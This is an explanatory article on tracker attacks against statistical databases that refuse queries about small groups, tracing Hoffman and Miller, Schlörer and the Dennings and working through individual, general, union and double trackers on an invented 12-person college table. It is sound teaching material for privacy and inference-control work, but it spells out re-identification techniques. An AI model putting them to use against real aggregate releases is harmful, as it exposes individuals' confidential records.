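# Tracker attacks on statistical databases that refuse questions about small groups

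## What is a statistical database, and why does it refuse questions about small groups?

A statistical database is a collection of individual records from which users may obtain only counts, sums and similar figures about groups. The United States Census Bureau runs the best-known example. Denning and Denning noted in *Data Security* (1979) that the law charges the bureau with collecting information on all citizens and publishing summaries that reveal nothing about any individual. A statistical database can also be part of a larger system. *Cryptography and Data Security* (Denning, 1982) describes a hospital database where doctors read their patients' records directly but researchers see only statistical summaries of the records.

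Summaries still contain information about individual records, so a user who compares enough summaries may be able to work out what one record contains. In the 1970s many designers believed they could prevent this by having the system refuse any question about too small a group. The computer scientists Jan Schlörer, Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that this usually fails, because users can recover the refused answers by combining permitted questions using formulas known as trackers. Refusing questions about small groups was still a sensible response to an older and simpler attack.

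### The data banks of the 1960s

In April 1965, a committee of the Social Science Research Council recommended that the US government set up a national data center. According to *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013), the committee had found that twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers had trouble finding out what existed, let alone using it. The agencies had obtained much of this data under a pledge of confidentiality. The committee thought the center could keep the pledge by giving scholars aggregate figures.

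Officials at the Bureau of the Budget, which oversaw federal statistics as part of the President's executive office, repeated the assurance. They wanted a purely statistical data bank, not an "intelligence" center, according to *Americans on File*, a newspaper report of May 1968. Much of the public did not believe them. According to Kraus, people feared that the government would keep secret dossiers, and the data bank was never built. The wider dispute over privacy led to the Privacy Act of 1974.

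Time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, were spreading. Hoffman (1969), in *Computers and Privacy*, surveyed these systems and found that nearly all of them protected data only by file, so anyone with the right password could see everything in a file. Hoffman wrote that few people had studied what to do when some users should see only part of a file. One possible answer was to release only statistics.

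The terminal also let users choose the statistics. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) points out that census agencies had long protected their publications by treating the data before release. An agency that prints tables knows in advance which figures it will release, but a user at a terminal writes the questions and can base each one on the answers to earlier ones.

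### Records, formulas and queries

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) used a simple model of the problem in *The Tracker*. The database holds *n* records, one for each individual. Every record has category fields, which are used to select records, and data fields, which hold quantities. One field may do both jobs. A record may also contain a name or other unique identifier, but no statistical query can use it.

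The example database lists 12 people in the College of Mathematical Sciences at an invented university. CS stands for computer science, Stat for statistics, Prof for professor, Adm for administrator and Stu for student. The last column records political contributions.

| No. | Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary ($K) | Contribution ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adams | M | CS | Prof | 20 | 50 |
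| 2 | Baker | M | Math | Prof | 15 | 100 |
| 3 | Cook | F | Math | Prof | 25 | 200 |
| 4 | Dodd | F | CS | Prof | 15 | 50 |
| 5 | Engel | M | Stat | Prof | 18 | 0 |
| 6 | Flynn | F | Stat | Prof | 22 | 150 |
| 7 | Grady | M | CS | Adm | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | Hayes | M | Math | Prof | 18 | 500 |
| 9 | Irons | F | CS | Stu | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | Jones | M | Stat | Adm | 20 | 15 |
| 11 | Knapp | F | Math | Prof | 25 | 100 |
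| 12 | Lord | M | CS | Stu | 3 | 0 |
| | **Total** | | | | **194** | **1,195** |

A user specifies a group by writing a characteristic formula, which combines category values with AND, OR and NOT. The records that match the formula are its query set. For example, the query set of "M AND CS" contains the records of Adams, Grady and Lord.

COUNT(C) returns the number of records in the query set of a formula C, so COUNT(M AND CS) is 3. SUM(C; field) adds up the values of one data field over the query set. Baker and Dodd earn $15K, so SUM($15K salary; contribution) is $100 + $50 = $150. A formula may also contain a comparison such as "salary at most $15K", which is short for a list of salary values joined by OR. The people in that larger group contributed $180 in total.

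Counts and sums are both cases of a more general query, in which the system returns the sum of *v*<sup>m</sup> over all records in the query set, where *v* is the value of the chosen data field in a record. With m = 0, every record contributes 1, so the result is the count. With m = 1, the result is the ordinary sum, and dividing it by the count gives the average. Higher powers are used to compute the variance and similar measures. The notation q(C) stands for any query of this form, so whatever holds for q(C) holds for both counts and sums.

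A compromise occurs when a user deduces from the answers something confidential that he did not already know about a person. It is positive if he learns a value, for instance that Baker gave $100, and negative if he only rules one out, for instance by learning that Baker did not give $200. Denning and colleagues call a database secure only if neither kind of compromise is possible. This standard is demanding because a negative compromise may tell the user very little.

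### How counts give away a record

In 1966, Edgar Dunn, the consultant who reviewed the data center plan for the Budget Bureau, argued before a House subcommittee that summaries would protect people. At the same hearings, the engineer Paul Baran doubted that a statistical data bank differed much from a bank of dossiers. Lance Hoffman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and W. F. Miller, the university's vice-president for research, published the basic attack in the trade magazine *Datamation* in May 1970. Their article, *Getting a Personal Dossier from a Statistical Data Bank*, gave a procedure that anyone could follow.

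In their first example, a user knows that John Doe's record is in the data bank and wants to find out whether Doe earns more than $50,000 a year. The user also knows that Doe is a 39-year-old lawyer with an LLB degree, has four children, has married twice and lives in New York City. He asks how many people in the data bank fit this description, and the answer is 57. He then adds the condition that they earn more than $50,000, and the answer is again 57. Everyone who fits the description, including Doe, therefore earns more than $50,000. The system returned only two counts, so the method would have worked even if the data bank had stored no names.

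In the second example, the user knows the same things about Richard Roe as about Doe, and also that Roe graduated from Harvard in 1948 and received a master's degree from MIT in 1950. This time the count is 1, so the description fits only Roe. To learn whether he has a criminal record, the user adds the condition "has been convicted of a felony" and asks again. If the count is still 1, Roe has a conviction; if it is 0, he has none. The user can then replace the felony condition with others to learn about Roe from the data bank's remaining fields.

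The general algorithm only needs the system to report how many people have a given property and to accept several properties joined by AND. Suppose the user knows that Mr. X has properties P<sub>1</sub> to P<sub>r</sub> and wants to find out whether he also has property P<sub>0</sub>.

1. He asks for COUNT(P<sub>1</sub> AND … AND P<sub>r</sub>). If the answer is greater than 1, he does not know enough to single out Mr. X, and the method fails.
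2. If the answer is 1, he asks for COUNT(P<sub>1</sub> AND … AND P<sub>r</sub> AND P<sub>0</sub>). An answer of 1 means that Mr. X has the property, and an answer of 0 means that he does not.

The John Doe example is a variation for the case where step 1 fails. If the count is greater than 1 but stays the same when the user adds P<sub>0</sub>, the whole group has the property, including Mr. X. If the count changes, Hoffman and Miller say, the user cannot tell whether Mr. X has it. There is an exception when the count drops to 0, because then nobody in the group has the property, including Mr. X. Denning and Schlorer note more generally that releasing a count of zero always produces a negative disclosure.

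This depends on preknowledge, which is what the user already knows about the person before asking anything. Schlörer (1975), in *Identification and Retrieval of Personal Records from a Statistical Data Bank*, describes two steps. The user first identifies the person's record from preknowledge and then retrieves the rest of it. The identifying facts can be harmless ones that a colleague would know, such as Roe's degrees and the size of his family.

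The same method works on the college database. Someone who knows that Dodd is a female professor of computer science asks for COUNT(F AND CS AND Prof) and gets 1. He adds the condition "$15K salary" and gets 1 again, so Dodd earns $15K. If he had guessed $20K, the answer would have been 0. He would have learned only that she doesn't earn $20K, which is called a negative compromise, and would have had to guess again. If he asks for a sum instead, he doesn't need to guess, because the total salary of a group of one is that person's salary.

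### A lower limit and an upper limit

The obvious defense is to refuse questions about very small groups. Hoffman and Miller observed that census bureaus already avoided publishing summaries with small counts, though their own proposal was for the system to monitor its users. A system that answers queries can apply the census policy by setting a lower limit *k* on the size of the query set. Any *k* of 2 or more stops the attack on Roe at its first step, because the system no longer confirms that a description fits exactly one person. It also withholds the answers of 1 and 0 that the second step depends on.

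One reason to set k higher than 2 is that either member of a group of two can use the group's total to work out the other's value. Dodd and Irons are the only women in the computer science department, and their salaries add up to $18K. An outsider learns little from that total, but Irons can subtract her own $3K salary to get Dodd's. Denning and Schlorer note that a system may therefore treat statistics on groups of two as sensitive as well.

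A lower limit does less against the John Doe variation. With k = 50, a large data bank would still answer both questions about Doe, since 57 people fit each of them. Doe is protected because 57 people seldom all share a trait worth hiding. Hoffman and Miller acknowledge that the count will have to be small for the variation to work in practice. Raising k makes it less likely that everyone counted shares such a trait, but doesn't rule it out.

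The lower limit also has a hole in it, which Denning and colleagues demonstrate on Dodd. Suppose that the system refuses groups that are too small but answers questions about groups of any larger size. The user first asks for the number of people who are professors or are not professors. The condition is true of everybody, and the answer is 12. He then asks for COUNT(NOT (F AND CS AND Prof)), the number of people who are anything other than a female professor of computer science, and receives 11. The difference is 1, and he knows that the description fits only Dodd. Two sums complete the job:

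- the salaries of all 12 people come to $194K;
- the salaries of the 11 people outside the description come to $179K.

Dodd earns $194K − $179K = $15K. Neither sum covers a small group, and neither would look sensitive on its own. But anyone who knows the total can find Dodd's salary by asking for the sum of everyone else's.

Refusing only the question about all 12 people would not help, because anyone could get the same total by adding the men's salaries ($104K) to the women's ($90K). The system therefore has to refuse the question about the 11. For the same reason, it must refuse any question whose query set leaves out fewer than k records, so the upper limit on the size of a query set is n − k.

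Denning and Denning say the upper limit is needed when a query language lets users ask for the complement of a group. But even without NOT, the limit would still be needed as long as the language had OR. In the college database, "M OR Math OR Stat OR Adm OR Stu" selects exactly the 11 people other than Dodd.

The two limits together make up the query-set-size restriction, or size rule for short. With n records in the database, the system answers a query q(C) only if

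k ≤ COUNT(C) ≤ n − k,

and otherwise it refuses. Setting k = 0 means no restriction, and k cannot exceed n/2 if the system is to answer anything. For the college with k = 2, the system answers questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. With k = 6 it would answer only questions about exactly six.

The model also assumes that nobody adds, changes or deletes a record during the attack. If the college hired another statistician between the two sums, the difference would no longer be Dodd's salary. Changes can also help an attacker, since subtracting the total before a single hire from the total after it reveals the new employee's pay. Denning and Schlorer judge that this added risk is serious mainly where the people who ask for statistics can also update the records, and that a designer can probably ignore it elsewhere.

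The size rule takes little computation or storage. The system counts the matching records, compares the count with two limits, and keeps no record of the user's earlier questions.

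## How can permitted questions expose one person's record?

Under the size rule, the system refuses questions about Dodd alone or about the other 11 people. It still answers questions about medium-sized groups, and two of those groups may differ by a single person. Denning and Schlorer give the example of an electrical engineering department with only one female professor. Both the group of all professors and the group of male professors can be well within the size limits, so anyone who gets the total salary of each can subtract the second from the first to find hers.

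Jan Schlörer, of the University of Ulm, turned this kind of subtraction into a general method. His 1975 paper, *Identification and Retrieval of Personal Records from a Statistical Data Bank*, presents it as a way to retrieve a person's complete record despite the usual restrictions on output. The method uses a formula that Denning and colleagues call an individual tracker, because it helps the user "track down" more facts about one person.

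### Splitting a description in two

Suppose the user knows enough about a person to write a formula C that matches only her record. The system refuses any query about C, because one person is fewer than k. The user therefore splits C into two parts, A and B, so that C = A AND B. The tracker is

T = A AND NOT B.

It selects the people who fit the first part of the description but not the second. Everyone in A either fits B, and so belongs to C, or doesn't, and so belongs to T. Nobody belongs to both. A count or sum over A is therefore the figure for C plus the figure for T, which gives

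q(C) = q(A) − q(T).

In the earlier example of the college database with k = 2, the limits are 2 and 10. The user knows that Dodd is a female professor of computer science. He sets A = F and B = CS AND Prof, so the tracker selects the women who are not computer science professors.

| Group | Members | Count | Total salary ($K) | Total contribution ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: women | Cook, Dodd, Flynn, Irons, Knapp | 5 | 90 | 510 |
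| T: women who are not computer science professors | Cook, Flynn, Irons, Knapp | 4 | 75 | 460 |
| C = A without T | Dodd | 1 | 15 | 50 |

The user sees only the figures in the first two rows, not the names. The counts differ by 5 − 4 = 1, so he learns that his description fits one person, which the size rule was supposed to hide. He then subtracts the salaries to find that Dodd earns $90K − $75K = $15K, and subtracts the contributions to find that Dodd gave $510 − $460 = $50. This took six questions, each about at least four people.

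The count of 1 doesn't prove that the record is Dodd's. The user has to know from another source that she is in the database, and what he knows about her has to match her record. If she had left the college and another woman had taken her post, the same arithmetic would give him the other woman's salary.

The user can also choose how to split the description. Its three traits can be divided in six ways, depending on which go into A. Four of these work at k = 2. He can put "female", "computer science" or "professor" alone into A, or "female" and "professor" together. The other two fail because they leave only one person in T. A and T differ only by Dodd, so A must match at least k + 1 people to leave k in T, and at most n − k people. The user doesn't need to work this out beforehand, because he can try another split if the system refuses one of his questions.

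Removing NOT from the query language would not prevent this. According to Schlörer, the technique works in any query language that has AND and either NOT or OR. In the college, for instance, the women who are not computer science professors are those who work in mathematics or statistics or are administrators or students, so a user can select the same four people with the formula "F AND (Math OR Stat OR Adm OR Stu)".

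### Guessing with counts

Schlörer wrote about a data bank that returned only counts. A user of such a system cannot ask for total salaries, so he has to guess a value and test it, as Hoffman and Miller's users did. Let X be the trait he wants to test, such as "$15K salary". He too needs COUNT(C AND X), but unlike them he cannot ask for it directly.

The obvious approach is to count the people with trait X in A and in T, and subtract. But few people may have the trait. Dodd is the only woman who earns $15K, so the system would refuse to count the women with that salary. Schlörer avoided the problem by keeping the whole of T in the question:

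COUNT(C AND X) = COUNT(T OR (A AND X)) − COUNT(T).

The first group on the right contains everyone in T, plus anyone else in A who has the trait. Dodd is the only other person in A, so the group's count is one more than T's if she has the trait and equal to T's if she doesn't.

Denning and colleagues work through two guesses at Dodd's salary. To test $25K, the user asks for the number of women who either are not computer science professors or earn $25K. Cook and Knapp both earn that much, but they are already in T, so the answer is 4. Subtracting the 4 people in T leaves 0, so Dodd does not earn $25K. When the user tries $15K, the answer is 5, and the difference of 1 shows that Dodd earns $15K.

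Once the system has answered the questions about A and T, it cannot refuse any of these tests. Those answers show that T contains at least k people and A contains at most n − k. The group in each test includes all of T and lies entirely inside A, so its size is also within the limits. This holds for any trait X, however rare or sensitive, so a user who has found one working split can go through the rest of the record field by field without being refused.

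### Subtracting sums

Guessing can be slow when a field has many possible values. If salaries were whole thousands from $0K to $31K, a user who tried the 32 possibilities one by one might need 31 tests. A question about salaries of at most $15K would rule out half the possibilities at once, and five such tests would be enough to find the value. Two sums reveal the salary without guessing, even if it is an unusual figure that the user would not think to try.

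Denning and colleagues credit Jacob Palme with showing in 1974 that Hoffman and Miller's approach works for sums as well as counts. They themselves proved that the individual tracker works for every query of the form q(C). For sums, their formula q(C) = q(A) − q(T) is Palme's result. The formula for testing a trait with counts comes from Schlörer.

Of the two methods, sums are better for quantities such as salaries. Categories, such as departments or diagnoses, can't be added up, so the user tests the possible values with counts. With Schlörer's method, a yes-or-no trait, such as whether someone has a criminal conviction, takes only one test, because the user already knows COUNT(T).

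### Padding groups that are too small

Sometimes the traits the user knows are so rare that A or T falls below the lower limit. Schlörer's solution, known as padding, was to add unrelated people to both groups so that the system would answer, and then subtract their contribution. Denning and colleagues call the formula that selects these extra people a mask.

Suppose that the user had split Dodd's description differently, with A = F AND CS and B = Prof. Only Dodd and Irons fit A, and only Irons fits T. With k = 2, the system would answer the question about A but refuse the one about T. The user can get around this by adding the men in the statistics department, Engel and Jones, who together earn $38K:

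- A with the mask contains Dodd, Irons, Engel and Jones, who earn $56K in total;
- T with the mask contains Irons, Engel and Jones, who earn $41K in total.

The difference is again $15K. Engel and Jones appear in both totals, so their salaries cancel out. The user doesn't need to know what they earn, or even how many of them there are. In general,

q(C) = q(A OR mask) − q(T OR mask).

Denning and colleagues require that nobody in the mask also belong to A. If A includes only women, any group of men meets this requirement. The subtraction would still work with some overlap, as long as the mask excluded the person the user is targeting. If Dodd were in the mask, she would be in both totals and her salary would cancel out.

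The mask must also be large enough to bring T up to at least k people without taking A above n − k. A user who picks too small a group gets a refusal and can choose a larger one. Tests with counts work as before, with the padded groups in place of A and T. If the user tests whether Dodd earns $15K, the number of people in the mask who earn $15K doesn't matter, since the count already includes them.

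### When the description fits two people

A mask gets around the limit on small groups, but it can't replace knowledge the user lacks about the person. Denning and colleagues show this with a user who knows only that Dodd is a woman in the computer science department. With k = 2, he can ask directly and learn that two people fit this description. He can still form a tracker with A = F and B = CS, which makes T the three women in other departments.

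He then tests a salary of $15K. Four women either work outside computer science or earn $15K. Subtracting the three who work outside computer science leaves one, so one of the two women in computer science earns $15K, but he can't tell whether it is Dodd or Irons. Sums don't identify her either, because they give him only the two women's combined salary of $18K.

He still learns that Dodd doesn't earn $25K, because a test of that salary gives 3 − 3 = 0, which rules it out for both women. This is a negative compromise of her record. He also knows now that one woman earns $15K and that the two earn $18K together, so Dodd earns either $15K or $3K. If he later hears that she is a professor, he can form the tracker from the first example and find out which. If both women had earned the same amount, he wouldn't have needed the extra fact, as in the John Doe example.

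### How much a user has to know

The danger of individual trackers therefore depends on how many facts it takes to single out one person. The college example is too small and artificial to show this, but Schlörer tested it on real data. According to a 1979 account by Denning and colleagues, he chose 100 records at random from a medical database and found that 98 of them could be uniquely identified with ten or fewer characteristics.

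Ten facts can single out so many people because each added fact multiplies the number of possible combinations. Ten yes-or-no traits can combine in 1,024 ways, and ten traits with four possible values each can combine in more than a million. People are not spread evenly over these combinations, and some will share even a long description with somebody else. But a database would need a great many records before most combinations each matched many people.

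The sample was small, so the share for the whole database could plausibly have been a few points lower than 98%. The result also comes from a single medical database, and others might record fewer or coarser details about each person. A larger uncertainty is whether anyone would know the necessary facts. A colleague or relative might know ten things about a patient, but the database would have to record those same things, in the same categories. Schlörer's figure is the share of people who would be exposed to a user with the right preknowledge. It doesn't measure how many such users there are, which depends on what else they can look up.

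That has become easier since the 1970s. *Re-identification potential of structured health data*, a German article from 2024, uses the term "key variables" for traits that also appear in other data sources, possibly alongside a name and address. A user with access to such a source doesn't need to know the person. The article deals with health records from which the names have been removed, a different setting from Schlörer's, but the first step of the attack is the same. The risk of identification rises with the number of key variables and their level of detail. An exact age, for example, matches fewer people than a five-year age band.

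The size rule doesn't make this first step harder, because the user can check whether his description is unique by subtracting COUNT(T) from COUNT(A). If it still fits several people, he can add another trait and check again. Each extra trait also gives him more ways to split the description, and so more trackers to try. But he can't reuse a tracker on someone else. The one in the first example was built from facts about Dodd, so to find Flynn's salary he has to start again with what he knows about Flynn.

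## How can one formula answer every refused question?

Denning and colleagues removed the need for a new tracker for each person with what they call a general tracker. It is any formula T whose query set holds between 2k and n − 2k records:

2k ≤ COUNT(T) ≤ n − 2k.

In the college database with k = 2, any formula that matches between 4 and 8 people can serve as the tracker T, such as "M", which matches the seven men. T doesn't have to describe the person or group the user is asking about, and he can choose it without knowing anything about anyone in the database. With T = M, he can find Dodd's salary, Flynn's salary, or any other count or sum that the size rule withholds.

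Denning points out that the attacker still needs some knowledge to link a figure to a named person. But he could first count the people who fit one combination of traits after another, note which combinations fit only one person, and retrieve the rest of those records before trying to find out whose they are.

### Counting a small group twice

The user begins by asking about T and about everyone outside T. The two answers add up to the figure for the whole database:

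Q = q(T) + q(NOT T).

For counts, Q is the number of records, n. For salaries, it is the total payroll.

Now suppose that the system refuses q(C) because C matches fewer than k people. The user asks about two larger groups instead, C OR T and C OR NOT T, and calculates

q(C) = q(C OR T) + q(C OR NOT T) − Q.

Anyone in C belongs to both of the larger groups, while anyone outside C belongs to exactly one, depending on whether they fit T. The sum of the two answers therefore includes everyone once and the members of C a second time. Subtracting Q, the figure for everyone, leaves the figure for C.

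Denning and colleagues use the method to find Dodd's salary again, with C = F AND CS AND Prof and T = M.

| Group | Members | Count | Total salary ($K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The men | 7 | 104 |
| NOT T | The women | 5 | 90 |
| C OR T | The men and Dodd | 8 | 119 |
| C OR NOT T | The women, including Dodd | 5 | 90 |

The first two rows give n = 7 + 5 = 12 and a payroll of $104K + $90K = $194K. The count for C is 8 + 5 − 12 = 1, so the description fits one person, and her salary is $119K + $90K − $194K = $15K.

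The user can find Flynn's salary with the same tracker. She is the only woman in the statistics department, and the men together with the women in statistics earn $126K, so her salary is $126K + $90K − $194K = $22K. The tracker can also show that a group is empty. For female administrators, the counts give 7 + 5 − 12 = 0, so no woman in the college is an administrator.

If the system returned only counts, he could test guesses one at a time as before, by making each guess part of C.

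### Why the system has to answer

The size rule permits both questions whenever C has fewer than k members. The group C OR T contains all of T, so it has at least 2k members. It cannot have more members than C and T have between them, which is fewer than k + (n − 2k) = n − k. Hence

2k ≤ COUNT(C OR T) < n − k,

and the system answers. The formula NOT T matches n − COUNT(T) records. This number also lies between 2k and n − 2k, so NOT T is itself a general tracker and the same argument covers C OR NOT T.

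The definition uses 2k where the size rule uses k to leave room for adding C. T must be at least k records below the upper limit, and so must NOT T, which requires T to have at least 2k members.

A formula without this much room may still work for some groups. Denning and colleagues show this with k = 3, when the system answers questions about 3 to 9 people and a general tracker must match exactly six. "Stat" matches only three, but it still reveals Dodd's salary:

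- the statisticians and Dodd are 4 people, who earn $75K;
- the people outside statistics, including Dodd, are 9 people, who earn $134K.

The result is $75K + $134K − $194K = $15K. The second group is already at the upper size limit, and the system answers the question only because Dodd was already in that group. The same formula fails for the two administrators, Grady and Jones. Jones is a statistician, so adding him to the people outside statistics makes a group of 10, which the system refuses. A general tracker works, by definition, for every C, but a user who wants only one person's salary may not need that guarantee.

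### Groups that are too large

The system also refuses q(C) when C has more than n − k members. Adding T to such a group can't make it smaller, so the system refuses q(C OR T) as well. But in this case NOT C has fewer than k members. The user can apply the method to NOT C and subtract the result from Q, which gives

q(C) = 2Q − q(NOT C OR T) − q(NOT C OR NOT T).

For example, suppose the user wants to know how much the people who are male or professors contributed to political campaigns. There are 11 of them, one more than the limit of 10 when k = 2. He takes T = M again and asks for four sums:

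- the men contributed $685;
- the women contributed $510;
- the men, together with anyone who is neither male nor a professor, contributed $695;
- the women, together with anyone who is neither male nor a professor, contributed $510.

The first two sums give Q = $1,195. The answer is therefore 2 × $1,195 − $695 − $510 = $1,185.

Subtracting the total for these 11 people from the total for the whole college leaves $10, which is the contribution of Irons, the one person outside the group. The total reveals this even though it looks harmless and a researcher might well ask for it without targeting anyone. The general tracker recovers this kind of answer as easily as it recovers an answer about one person.

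Denning and colleagues count two questions to find Q and at most four more to find q(C), because a user who doesn't know whether C is too small or too large may try both formulas. Denning later reduced the maximum total from six to five, since a refusal of q(C OR T) shows that C is too large. The user has to find Q only once for each field. After that, a small group takes two more questions and a large one three, however many records the database holds.

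### Padding with a single group

In the table for Dodd, C OR NOT T is the same group as NOT T, because Dodd is a woman. Her salary therefore drops out of the calculation everywhere except in C OR T, and the formula reduces to

q(C) = q(C OR T) − q(T) = $119K − $104K = $15K.

The user pads the question about Dodd with the men to get past the size rule, then subtracts the men. Denning and Schlorer call the formula that supplies the extra people a union tracker. They illustrate it with a table that sorts 165 records by two attributes, A and B.

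| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | b5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | 5 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 26 |
| **a2** | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 23 | 40 |
| **a3** | 13 | 18 | 2 | 27 | 4 | 64 |
| **a4** | 9 | 0 | 17 | 3 | 6 | 35 |
| **Total** | 28 | 25 | 41 | 38 | 33 | 165 |

Only one record combines a2 with b4, and the system should not confirm this. The user pads that record with the seven that combine a1 with b4. He asks for the count of both groups together, which is 8, and the count of the padding alone, which is 7, then subtracts to get 1. If k were 10, the system would refuse both questions, but he could pad with the 27 records that combine a3 with b4 and calculate 28 − 27 instead.

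With the masks described earlier, the user splits a person's description to make two groups and pads both. A union tracker needs no split, because the system answers a question about the padding alone. As with a mask, the padding must not include anyone in C.

Denning, who credits Schlörer with the idea, therefore defines a union tracker as a set of two or more formulas with no members in common. The user can always pad a question about a person with a formula that excludes that person. In the college, the formulas "M" and "F" work, because the user can pad a question about a woman with "M" and one about a man with "F". Each formula must match at least k and at most n − k − g records, where g is the size of the largest group that no formula can divide. In the college g is 2, because Cook and Knapp are both female mathematics professors who earn $25K and differ only in their contributions,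 which cannot appear in a formula.

If C contains several kinds of people, the user has to divide it into these indivisible groups, pad each one separately and add up the results. Denning considers this harder in general than using a general tracker, which pads all of C twice and doesn't require the user to divide it. Replacing Q with q(T) + q(NOT T) in the general tracker's formula makes the two paddings visible:

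q(C) = [q(C OR T) − q(T)] + [q(C OR NOT T) − q(NOT T)].

The first bracket gives the figure for members of C outside T, and the second gives the figure for those inside T. Every member of C appears in one bracket or the other, so the user doesn't need to know how C and T overlap.

### Why adding and subtracting works

These methods depend on counts and sums being additive, which means that if two groups have no members in common, the total for both together is the sum of their separate totals. A record adds the same amount to the total of any group it appears in, so a record that the user adds twice and subtracts once counts once.

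Sums of squares and higher powers are additive too, so the general tracker works for every query of the form q(C). Denning extends the method to sums of products, such as salary times contribution. A user who recovers all these figures for a refused group can also calculate its variance or the correlation between two fields, if the group has enough members for these to be defined.

Denning treats every tracker attack as a way of solving linear equations. The unknowns are the 12 salaries, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>12</sub>, and each answer gives the sum of some of them. For the padded group and the men, the equations are

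x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>4</sub> + x<sub>5</sub> + x<sub>7</sub> + x<sub>8</sub> + x<sub>10</sub> + x<sub>12</sub> = 119

x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>5</sub> + x<sub>7</sub> + x<sub>8</sub> + x<sub>10</sub> + x<sub>12</sub> = 104

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves x<sub>4</sub> = 15, Dodd's salary. The user can't see which unknowns are in each equation, but he knows that the groups differ only by the people who fit his description. Denning and Schlorer regard linear relations like these as the main reason that users can work out withheld statistics from released ones.

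### Averages and medians

The general tracker's formula doesn't work directly on averages, because averages are not additive. The men and Dodd earn $14.875K on average, the women earn $18K and the whole college earns about $16.167K. From these figures, the formula would give the wrong salary for Dodd, about $16.7K. If the system also returns counts, the user can get around this by multiplying each average by the size of its group to get the sum.

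A designer might then try to withhold both counts and sums. That isn't enough either. de Jonge (1983), in *Compromising Statistical Databases Responding to Queries about Means*, described how to attack a database that answers only questions about averages, with the same two limits on group size. The college database shows how averages alone can be enough. With k = 2, the system would answer all of these questions:

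| Group | Average salary ($K) |
|---|---|
| The men | 14.857 |
| The men and Dodd | 14.875 |
| The women in mathematics | 25 |
| The men and the women in mathematics | 17.111 |
| The men, Dodd and the women in mathematics | 16.9 |

When two groups combine, the new average is closer to the larger group's average, and the ratio of the two distances gives the groups' relative sizes. The average of 17.111 is 7.889 below the average for women in mathematics and 2.254 above the average for men. Dividing 7.889 by 2.254 gives 3.5, so there are 3.5 times as many men as women in mathematics. The same calculation with Dodd included gives 8.1 ÷ 2.025 = 4.

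The user can therefore measure every group in units of "the women in mathematics", without knowing how many there are. The men and Dodd together make up 4 units and the men alone make up 3.5, so the people who fit Dodd's description make up half a unit. The total salaries are 4 × 14.875 = 59.5 and 3.5 × 14.857 = 52. The difference is 7.5 for half a unit, so the average salary of the people who fit Dodd's description is $15K.

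This method takes more questions than a tracker and requires averages accurate to several decimal places. It also fails if the two groups the user combines have the same average. The user must also already know that only Dodd fits the description, because the averages would be the same if every record appeared twice.

Medians are not additive either, so trackers don't work on them, but a different attack does. Denning gives an example with students' grades. A user knows that two groups have only one student in common, Allen, and that no two students in the groups have the same grade. The median grade in each group is 3.4, so someone in each group must have a 3.4. Only one student can have that grade, so it must be Allen.

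## Would a larger minimum group size stop trackers?

A minimum of k = 2 allows many possible trackers in the college database. Raising k would allow fewer, and once k reaches a certain value, no general tracker can exist. Denning and colleagues worked out that value, and then found a second kind of tracker that works beyond it.

### The limit for general trackers

A general tracker must match between 2k and n − 2k people, which is possible only if 2k ≤ n − 2k, or k ≤ n/4. For the 12 people in the college, the largest such k is 3, and a general tracker must then match exactly six.

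If k rises from 2 to 3, "M" no longer qualifies as a tracker, because it matches seven people. But "Math OR Adm" matches six, the four people in the mathematics department and the two administrators. These six earn $113K, or $128K with Dodd added. The other six, who include Dodd, earn $81K. All twelve together earn $194K, so Dodd's salary is $128K + $81K − $194K = $15K. The larger k makes the user find another formula, but the user can again work out the answer to every refused question with it.

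### Two formulas, one inside the other

At k = 4, the system answers questions about 4 to 8 people. A general tracker would have to match at least 8 people and at most 4, which is impossible. For this situation Denning and colleagues devised the double tracker, a pair of formulas T and U that meets three conditions:

- everyone who fits T also fits U;
- k ≤ COUNT(T) ≤ n − 2k;
- 2k ≤ COUNT(U) ≤ n − k.

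If C has fewer than k members, then

q(C) = q(U) + q(C OR T) − q(T) − q(NOT (C AND T) AND U).

The formula is easier to follow with its terms in pairs:

q(C) = [q(C OR T) − q(T)] + [q(U) − q(NOT (C AND T) AND U)].

The first bracket is ordinary padding and gives the figure for the members of C outside T. In the second bracket, the user removes people instead of adding them, starting with U and taking out everyone in both C and T. Since T lies inside U, all of those people are in U, and the total falls by exactly their share.

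The size conditions ensure that the system answers all four questions. T has at most n − 2k members and C adds fewer than k, so the padded group has fewer than n − k members. U has at least 2k members and loses fewer than k, so more than k remain.

Denning and colleagues use T = Math and U = Prof to find Dodd's contribution at k = 4. Everyone in the mathematics department is a professor, so the first condition holds. The department has four members and the college has eight professors, the only sizes the other two conditions allow.

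| Group | Count | Total contribution ($) |
|---|---|---|
| U: professors | 8 | 1,150 |
| C OR T: the mathematics department and Dodd | 5 | 950 |
| T: the mathematics department | 4 | 900 |
| U without anyone in both C and T | 8 | 1,150 |

The counts give 8 + 5 − 4 − 8 = 1, so the description fits one person. Her contribution is $1,150 + $950 − $900 − $1,150 = $50.

Dodd is not in the mathematics department, so the second bracket is zero and the first bracket alone gives the answer. U is needed when some of C's members are in T. Suppose the user wants the total contribution of everyone who earns $15K. The system refuses because only Baker and Dodd earn that amount. The first bracket gives Dodd's $50 as before. Baker is in the mathematics department, and removing him from it would leave three people, too few for an answer, so the user instead removes him from the eight professors. The remaining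 seven contributed $1,050. The second bracket is therefore $1,150 − $1,050 = $100, and the answer is $150.

If C is too large, the user works with NOT C instead, as with a general tracker. A user who doesn't know whether C is too small or too large needs at most seven different questions.

The condition on T requires k ≤ n − 2k, so a double tracker can exist only if k is at most n/3. If k is exactly n/3, T must match one third of the records and U two thirds. If k is below n/4 and a general tracker exists, a double tracker adds nothing, because the general tracker can serve as both T and U.

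### Why one person needs less room

Both kinds of tracker have to work for any group the system refuses, and a refused group can have as many as k − 1 members. But a user targeting one person needs room for only one more record, so "Stat" could expose Dodd at k = 3 although it matched only three people.

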